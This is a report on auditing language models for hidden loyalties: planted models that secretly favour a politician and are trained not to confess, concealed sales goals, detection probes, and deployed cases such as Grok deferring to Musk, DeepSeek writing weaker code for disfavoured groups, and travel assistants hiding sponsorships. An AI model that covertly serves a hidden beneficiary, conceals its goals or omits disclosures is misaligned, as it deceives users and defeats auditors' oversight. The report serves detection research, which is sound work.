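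Matched controls address this problem. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 tests on the medium model with four other politicians' names. In the fixed tests, 18% of answers (9 of 50) revealed loyalty to the favoured politician, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. Untrained models never gave such answers in the fixed tests. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the favoured politician, 10% to 31%, overlaps those for the others. But he also stood out in Petri's conversations, on three of its four scoring scales. He did not stand out when Petri was given the name but not the condition.

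The medium model had no loyalty to the other four politicians, so its admissions about them were false. It was only about three times as likely to admit loyalty to its true principal as to one of the others. Its behaviour was much stronger evidence. It encouraged extreme users in 69.5% of conversations when its principal would gain and in none of 100 when someone else would. Even if the true rate for other politicians were 3.7%, the top of the 95% interval, the model would be about 19 times as likely to encourage these users when its principal would gain.

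### The cost of trying every name

An auditor who knows neither the principal's name nor the condition could test every combination and look for one that stands out. Each name would serve as a control for the others. But 200 possible principals and 50 possible conditions make 10,000 combinations, and running 20 Petri conversations for each would mean 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider even a moderately broad search prohibitively expensive.

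Random variation also becomes a problem. Suppose the auditor runs 50 fixed tests on each combination, and innocent combinations produce a false admission 6% of the time. The chance that an innocent combination yields at least nine admissions, as the favoured politician did, is 0.27%, so about 27 of the 10,000 would reach that threshold. The true combination would miss it more than 40% of the time. The auditor could set a lower threshold and retest every combination that reaches it, which would take far fewer tests than the first sweep.

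Lamerton and Roger suggest ranking candidates by how plausible a threat they are and using similarities between conditions to shorten the list. That would reduce the work, but the search would still fail if the real condition were missing from the list.

### When the loyalty spreads to similar politicians

Lamerton and Roger also tested a less selective version of the medium model. It encouraged extreme users in 77% of conversations when the favoured politician would gain, but also in 19% when another politician would. The second figure may be nearer 13%, because the automated judge overreported loyalty in those conversations. Encouragement that would benefit other politicians appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another, and it was most common for those who resembled the favoured politician.

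This model was trained to secretly favour one politician, but it also secretly favours his closest lookalike, so it is hard to say whom it serves. An auditor who tested only the lookalike and a few dissimilar politicians would have good statistical grounds for naming the lookalike as the intended principal. The controls therefore need to include people who resemble the suspect.

A model that seems to favour one politician may instead favour his political camp, with no special concern for him. An auditor could test this with a leadership contest between him and a politician from the same camp with similar views. A model that favours him personally would take his side, while one that favours only the camp would have no preference.

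The model may not serve him reliably either, because it showed the planted behaviour in 39% of conversations in which a user with extreme views opposed him. Lamerton and Roger infer that it had learned to respond to extreme content about him, whether or not he would gain. The selective version showed the behaviour in only 3 of 200 conversations in which the user either opposed him or had no extreme views, so its behaviour did depend on who would benefit, as one would expect if it were serving him.

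### Blind audits and looking inside the model

Investigators did better in an earlier game by Marks and colleagues (2025), *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Three of four teams found a model's hidden objective without being told what it was, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). However, the objective was to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training, so there was no beneficiary for the teams to identify. Some of the methods that recovered the objective also required access to the model's internals. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic who replicated the model found it difficult to audit with standard black-box techniques.

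Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. This is a generous standard for an accusation, since nine of the guesses may be wrong.

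Using ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs across all the behaviours. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text. On the models hardest to audit, no tool added more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary prompting often failed to bring out some behaviours at all, including the secret loyalty.

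In another of the hidden behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. An auditor might discover an activation condition like this without a list by having the model write users' messages. When the investigator did so, the model wrote as people who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. But a similar technique found nothing in Lamerton and Roger's models until the auditor knew the politician's name.

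Auditors with more access can examine the model's internal activity. In AuditBench, five tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the groups trained most strongly against confessing. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds a small trained component to a model so that the model describes behaviours it has learned. The paper reports that an investigator with this tool outperformed investigators with any of the earlier tools on the same benchmark.

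Some simpler methods look very accurate under favourable conditions. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave. However, they suspected that the planting method had made the signal unusually clear. 2vane's *LoyalLens* perfectly separated loyal models from matched controls, even on prompts that did not mention the favoured company. The training data for each loyal model and its control differed by only about 120 tokens, or word fragments, so the loyalty probably explains the separation.

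An auditor of a real system would rarely have such a clean counterpart to compare it with. A difference between the two models would also not reveal whom the suspect model serves. 2vane found that a probe for one principal did not work for another.

The training data can be informative too. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate how concerning each conversation was in samples of 100 training conversations. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, only one of the three with the highest rating was. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors will probably need to examine the training data and the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

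### What the customer said

An outsider may have only a conversation to examine. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider can learn from one when the assistant's instructions contain a hidden sales goal. They first asked 15 models to choose between two options in everyday situations, such as a $150 airline voucher and a $420 refund, then instructed each model to promote the option it had not chosen. The customer's message mentioned either a circumstance, such as being very short of money, or its opposite.

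Fourteen of the 15 models followed the hidden goals. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the operator's option rose from 14% without a hidden goal to 54% with one. Twelve of the 15 models exploited customers' distress or money worries.

Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's circumstances from ordinary sales talk. The best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing.

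The customer's message mattered far more in a test designed to isolate its effect. The researchers replaced what the customer had said about their circumstances with its opposite, and kept the 4,226 replies that were exploitative after one version but not the other. Because the reply was the same in both cases, a detector that read only the reply could do no better than chance, while one that also read the message was right 96% of the time. For instance, a sentence about easy monthly payments could exploit one customer's money worries and be harmless to another. Similarly, a push towards the flower in the maze helped Small only if Small wanted the flower.

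Models sometimes push an option without being instructed to, so even a correct finding of exploitation doesn't show that the business arranged it. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained other detectors to recognise pushes that came from the business's goal. They measured how often a detector rated such a push as more suspicious than a spontaneous one, where 50% is chance. The score was 95% when the instructions stated the goal without telling the assistant to hide it. When the assistant was told to hide the goal, the score fell to 61% for the open-source models and 53% for commercial models that the detectors had not seen before. Two people who judged 50 concealed cases were right 56% and 66% of the time.

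Training the detectors on several styles of instruction raised the 53% to 84%, so concealed goals leave some trace. But the detectors only had to decide whether the operator had set a goal, while an auditor looking for an unknown beneficiary would have many more candidates to consider.

### A changed name and a reworded sentence

Changing a name is the easiest way to make a matched control, but the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the name. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.9% of an AI model's answers changed. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed 14.1% of them, so the gender result may reflect sensitivity to rewording rather than gender bias.

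Yang and colleagues then re-examined an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Because the size of the edit matters, they compare each change with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than that of rewording, and none of those five involved gender. Repeating the original prompt is not an adequate baseline. Of 14 effects that exceeded the model's random variation between runs, 12 were no longer significant when compared with rewording.

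Suppose the office swaps the names of V and W in 200 pairs of offers, and its purchasing assistant switches to the other offer in 30 of them. If just rewording the offers produces 28 switches, the total is not evidence of favouritism, but the direction of the switches may be. Harmless rewording should move some choices towards V and others away, so if all 30 switches followed V's name, the office would have good reason to suspect that the assistant is loyal to V.

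Measuring direction also makes small biases easier to find. Yang and colleagues had a model decide whether biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, even though swapping genders changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did.

An effect may be real even if it is no larger than the effect of rewording. The medical study used only 100 cases, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the baseline too high. Yang and colleagues' most sensitive measures also require the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which outsiders often cannot see.

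Lamerton and Roger's four other politicians partly serve as a rewording baseline, since swapping one innocent name for another should not change the answers. A longer list of innocent names would give a better estimate of how much the answers vary by chance.

### What a welfare-weight audit would measure

None of these audits estimates welfare weights. Lamerton and Roger, like Sheshadri and colleagues, measure whether an auditor can detect a hidden behaviour, while Jiang and colleagues classify individual replies. A full audit would separate preference from stakes, as 2vane does, but for every candidate, and would compare each candidate's gains with the user's.

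For the purchasing assistant, the auditor would vary what each offer is worth to the user and to each candidate, then fit an equation such as

log [P(a) / P(b)] = β × (Δuser + w_V × ΔV + w_W × ΔW + …) + n_a − n_b

The weights and gains are the same as before. The new terms, n_a and n_b, are constant preferences for the names on the two offers, regardless of what the names' owners earn. The auditor needs both the weights and the name terms because either can explain a preference for V. The table gives the probability that an assistant buys from V when an unrelated seller's offer is equally good for the user and β is 1.

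| Assistant | V loses 2 | V gains nothing | V gains 1 | V gains 2 | V gains 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves only the user | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has a constant preference of 2 for V's name | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Gives V's gains the same weight as the user's | 12% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

If V always gained 2, an auditor could not tell the last two assistants apart. Orders that lose V money, such as sales below cost, would reveal the difference. 2vane's planted models resemble the assistant that likes V's name. An auditor should not dismiss such a preference as harmless, because someone may have planted it and V usually profits from it.

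A crude version of the calculation is possible for Lamerton and Roger's less selective model. The log-odds of the planted behaviour were about 1.8 higher on average in conversations involving the favoured politician than in conversations about other politicians. They moved a further 0.8 up or down depending on whether the user was for or against him. The model therefore seems to have responded more to his name than to his interests. Nobody varied how much he stood to gain, so these figures do not yet give a welfare weight.

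Besides the earlier checks on β and on changes of ownership, the auditor would need to test innocent firms and reworded offers to see how large a weight can appear by chance. The auditor would also need to repeat the tests under each suspected activation condition, because detecting a loyalty that acts in an unknown 1% of orders could take about 127,000 orders instead of 15.

For a rough estimate of the audit's size, suppose two candidates compete for each order with offers that are equally good for the user, and each candidate would randomly gain or lose 2 if the assistant chose its offer. At β = 1, 100 orders per candidate would give each weight a standard error of about 0.1, so a weight of 0.5 would be clearly distinguishable from zero, even among 100 candidates. Each order tests two candidates, so testing all 100 would take 5,000 orders, or 250,000 if the auditor had to repeat them under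 50 possible conditions.

Researchers could test this method on models with planted loyalties without telling the auditors which firm, if any, each model favours. The set should include models with no loyalty, models that merely prefer a famous brand, and models that behave honestly whenever they recognise a test. The results would show how often the method gave the true principal the largest weight and how often the auditors wrongly accused a firm.

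## Deployed systems that appeared to favour someone

Lamerton and Roger could check their auditors' answers because they had planted the loyalty themselves. When users suspect a deployed system of favouring someone, they can usually check that suspicion only against the developer's account, and the developer may be the suspected beneficiary. Even so, investigators have found good evidence of unequal treatment in several such systems, and in a few they have traced its cause.

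### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. Within days, users noticed that the chatbot sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its visible steps showed that it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), users saw it do the same with questions about abortion and US immigration.

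Grok's answer alone would have been very weak evidence that it was copying Musk. If an independent chatbot would say "Israel" half the time and one that copied Musk would always say it, the answer is only twice as likely to come from the copier. But an independent chatbot would hardly ever restrict a search to Musk's posts, so a single visible search was much stronger evidence. If Grok had instead relied on what it learned in training about Musk's opinions, users would have had to ask many questions to notice the pattern.

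When Willison asked Grok for its standing instructions, the ones it gave included looking for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk. This was evidence against the obvious explanation, that the behaviour came from an xAI instruction. Willison guessed that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation and treated the behaviour as a fault.

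Some of the evidence fits this account. When Willison asked Grok whom "one" should support, rather than whom it supported, it compared both sides' arguments at length. In another user's session, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". A model designed to spread Musk's views would be expected to search for them in those cases too. But these were single trials, and Grok's answers vary between runs. A better test would be to tell the model that a different company had built it. If xAI was right, Grok should then search for the views of that company's owner, whereas a model designed to spread Musk's views would still search for his.

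xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Even if this stopped the searches, it would not show how they began, because the instruction could suppress a planted habit as easily as an accidental one. It could also hide a remaining preference by removing the visible sign of it. In November 2025 Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, noted that Grok was insisting that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. This flattery may have had a different cause, but it shows that the July change did not end Grok's favouritism towards Musk.

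Consulting Musk's opinions is also different from serving his interests. To tell the two apart, an investigator could ask about a policy that Musk has publicly endorsed but that would cost his companies money. A model that defers to him would support the policy, while one that promotes his financial interests would oppose it.

### DeepSeek's code for groups that Beijing dislikes

The security company CrowdStrike found a possible case in which the evidence was a pattern of outcomes. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. The researchers repeated each task five times with each of 121 descriptions of the customer, none relevant to the task. A second language model graded the security of the code. On a sample of 85 programs, its judgments of which code was vulnerable matched a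 human reviewer's 91% of the time.

CrowdStrike reports that 19% of the programs were vulnerable when the customer was not described, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also reports statistically significant increases for descriptions that mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

The Tibet comparison changes both the place and the type of system. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes an earlier *Washington Post* story on the same research, which gave a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. Against that baseline, mentioning Tibet added 4.4 percentage points instead of 8.2. With 250 programs per description, the two rates correspond to 68 and 57 vulnerable programs, a gap that chance could easily produce. Uren suspected that CrowdStrike had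 chosen an especially bad result, because it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other contexts. The significant increases are better evidence, but readers cannot judge their size.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write programs for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the program and then declined to help. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without any filters that DeepSeek's app might add, so the refusals must have come from the model's training.

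The apparent beneficiary is the Chinese government, which might find it easier to spy on critics who use insecure software. The *Post* story offered three explanations: the government might have ordered the sabotage, the training data might have contained worse code from places like Tibet, or the model might have inferred on its own that rebellious regions should get flawed code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Communist Party values may have given certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spillover from narrow training "emergent misalignment".

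Several details suggest a side effect rather than sabotage. The rate of flawed code was much higher for the Islamic State, at 42.1%, and Western models refuse to help that group at all. DeepSeek-R1 may therefore write worse code for anyone it associates with something bad. In CrowdStrike's example of a program for a Tibetan financial institution, the code was not valid PHP, the language the customer needed, and code that doesn't run is of little use for spying. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* adds that American customers got the most secure code, which would be strange if the model were sabotaging Beijing's rivals.

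It is also uncertain how robust the effect is. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, an informal replication by gersonkroiz, tried four approaches and found no noticeable difference between politically sensitive descriptions and a control. With only 100 programs per description, the approach closest to CrowdStrike's would miss a rise from 19% to 27% about 70% of the time. The grader also rated 85% of the programs vulnerable even without a sensitive description, so it evidently applied a different standard from CrowdStrike's. The failed replication is a reason for caution but does not refute the original finding.

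### Later tests with American customers

A model serving the Chinese government would probably target organisations worth spying on as well as groups that Beijing dislikes. In 2026 two companies tested how Chinese models treat such customers.

Booz Allen (2026), a consultancy that works for the US government, compared four Chinese coding models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to its technical appendix, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government, and one of them produced 130% more vulnerabilities. Claude showed no such difference, though one American model is a small comparison group. The Chinese models also refused politically sensitive tasks about the Chinese Communist Party but carried out identical tasks about Russia, which shows that the refusals depended on whose interests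 were at stake and not just on the kind of task.

In October, Luria (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. An app for a democracy group in Hong Kong was 28% more likely to expose every user's private data to other users. Luria's company, Hirundo, then altered the model to remove its political alignment, and the gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model built working apps as often as the original.

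Altering the model tests the cause more directly than comparing more of the code it writes. If Qwen3-Coder had learned from worse examples of code for American contractors, removing its political alignment would probably not have closed the gap. But the result fits both a side effect of political training and deliberate sabotage, because the alteration could have removed either. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, so an independent replication would be valuable.

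In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. An American agency that gets less secure code from such a model has reason to switch, whether or not anyone intended the difference.

### Favouring the developer

American companies' products also show favouritism, and investigators have sometimes located its source by testing the same model in two settings. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked several models the same questions and measured how far each one's answers differed from the rest. On 50 questions about sensitive topics involving Meta, the company's own chatbot stood out, but the openly released version of Llama 4, the model behind that chatbot, did not. This suggests the difference came from something Meta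 had added for its chatbot.

DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar split. The version on DeepSeek's website gave unusual answers about topics sensitive to China, while a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Neither stood out on sensitive American topics. The refusals CrowdStrike observed, by contrast, came from the model without any added filters, so a single product can have biases from more than one source. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) calls for methods that separate bias caused by guardrails from bias caused by training data.

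Such a difference can still mislead an investigator about who benefits. DeepSeek's website version also gave unusual answers about censorship by Meta, a company it has no obvious reason to protect, and may have been reacting to the subject of censorship. Arbabi and Kerschbaum therefore present their method as a way to detect deviations from other models, not to detect intentions.

Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* provides a more detailed case. In its experiments, coding agents wrote programs that needed to call an AI model. Anthropic's Claude Code usually chose Anthropic's software kit, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When the researchers described the rival's kit as better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code did not. The researchers then ran the same Claude model without the Claude Code program around it.

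| Choice by Claude Opus 4.6 | In Claude Code | Without Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Anthropic's kit when free to choose | Over 80% | 22% |
| Chose Anthropic's kit after reading that OpenAI's was better | 88% | 16% |
| Appointed itself as judge despite a recommendation to use a rival | 92% | 7% |

Most of the favouritism therefore came from Claude Code, the program surrounding the model. Claude Code includes a description of when to use a tool for working with Anthropic's models. In one reasoning trace, the model cited this description as a reason to choose Anthropic, although it was not an instruction to prefer the company. Running the model directly removed the description along with the rest of Claude Code. Removing only the description would show whether it was responsible.

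When the agents graded code with randomly assigned authorship, neither gave meaningfully higher marks to code attributed to its own company's model. An auditor who tested only code reviews would have missed the preference that appeared in other tasks. Where it did appear, Anthropic might have planned it, or might have included a useful tool without foreseeing the effect.

### Sponsored flights

Researchers can study what favouritism looks like when the beneficiary is known by supplying the commercial motive themselves. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant. The booking company's instructions encouraged, but did not require, the assistant to favour certain airlines, which earned the company a commission. The assistant then chose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper unsponsored one.

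Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random for each trial, so bias toward particular airlines cannot explain the overall result.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they mentioned the alternative. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed it, although it hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted. An auditor who looked only for false claims or excessive praise would have missed the omission.

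View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the models were following instructions, not steering customers on their own initiative. That fairly describes the cause, but the customer still pays the higher fare. It also objects that the cheapest flight is not always the best for the customer, which matters more for wealthy travellers. The models recommended sponsored flights to them 64% of the time, compared with 49% for poorer travellers.

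Wu and colleagues also fitted an equation much like the one proposed above for a welfare-weight audit:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra fare ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of the stakes, and β and γ are the weights it gives to the customer's money and the company's commission. Elsewhere in this report, β measures reliability. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission.

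Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table* and found the same contrast. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. An auditor who looked only for a welfare weight on the company's revenue would have found almost nothing, even though the company's instructions led to the recommendations. Like 2vane's planted models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a preference that hardly depended on how much the beneficiary stood to gain.

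Maier and colleagues tested twelve models, ten with open weights and two from OpenAI. A short request from the customer to list the flights in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one nearly eliminated the sponsored recommendations. Their rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models.

The table may not explain the whole effect, because the request also told the assistant to choose by price. Without a table, asking for the cheapest acceptable flight reduced the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. Either request protects customers well, but both are weak tests of loyalty, because an honest assistant that had recommended the more expensive flight for its quality would also switch when told to choose by price.

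The replication also shows that these measurements depend heavily on the grader. Three language models graded the same 1,000 replies and put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. Investigators should therefore use the same grader when comparing groups and be wary of comparing absolute rates across studies.

### From different treatment to intended service

Even a well-measured difference in treatment may not show whether anyone intended it. Suppose an investigator thinks accidental bias in a coding model is ten times as likely as deliberate sabotage. If both would make code for Tibetan customers equally insecure, the odds of sabotage remain 1 to 10 however many insecure programs the investigator finds.

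Some behaviour would be much harder to explain as an accident. For instance, the code might contain a hidden password that only one intelligence agency knew. Suppose a sabotaged model would hide such a password in one of every 1,000 programs it wrote, and an accidentally biased model in one of every million. Finding one would then raise the odds of sabotage from 1:10 to 100:1. Investigators should therefore examine what each flaw allows and who could exploit it, as well as how many flaws there are.

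Otherwise, an investigator needs records or testimony from inside the company, which outsiders often cannot get. An August 2026 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that no rule requires developers and deployers of AI agents to disclose their conflicts of interest. It proposes a legal duty of loyalty to users, especially in areas such as finance and healthcare.

A developer's response to the discovery of a bias can provide some further evidence of intent. If the developer learns that its system is biased in its favour and chooses to keep the bias without telling users, the continuing benefit is intentional even if the bias began by accident. A quick correction is weaker evidence of innocence, because a developer that had planted the bias would also have reason to remove it once the public knew.
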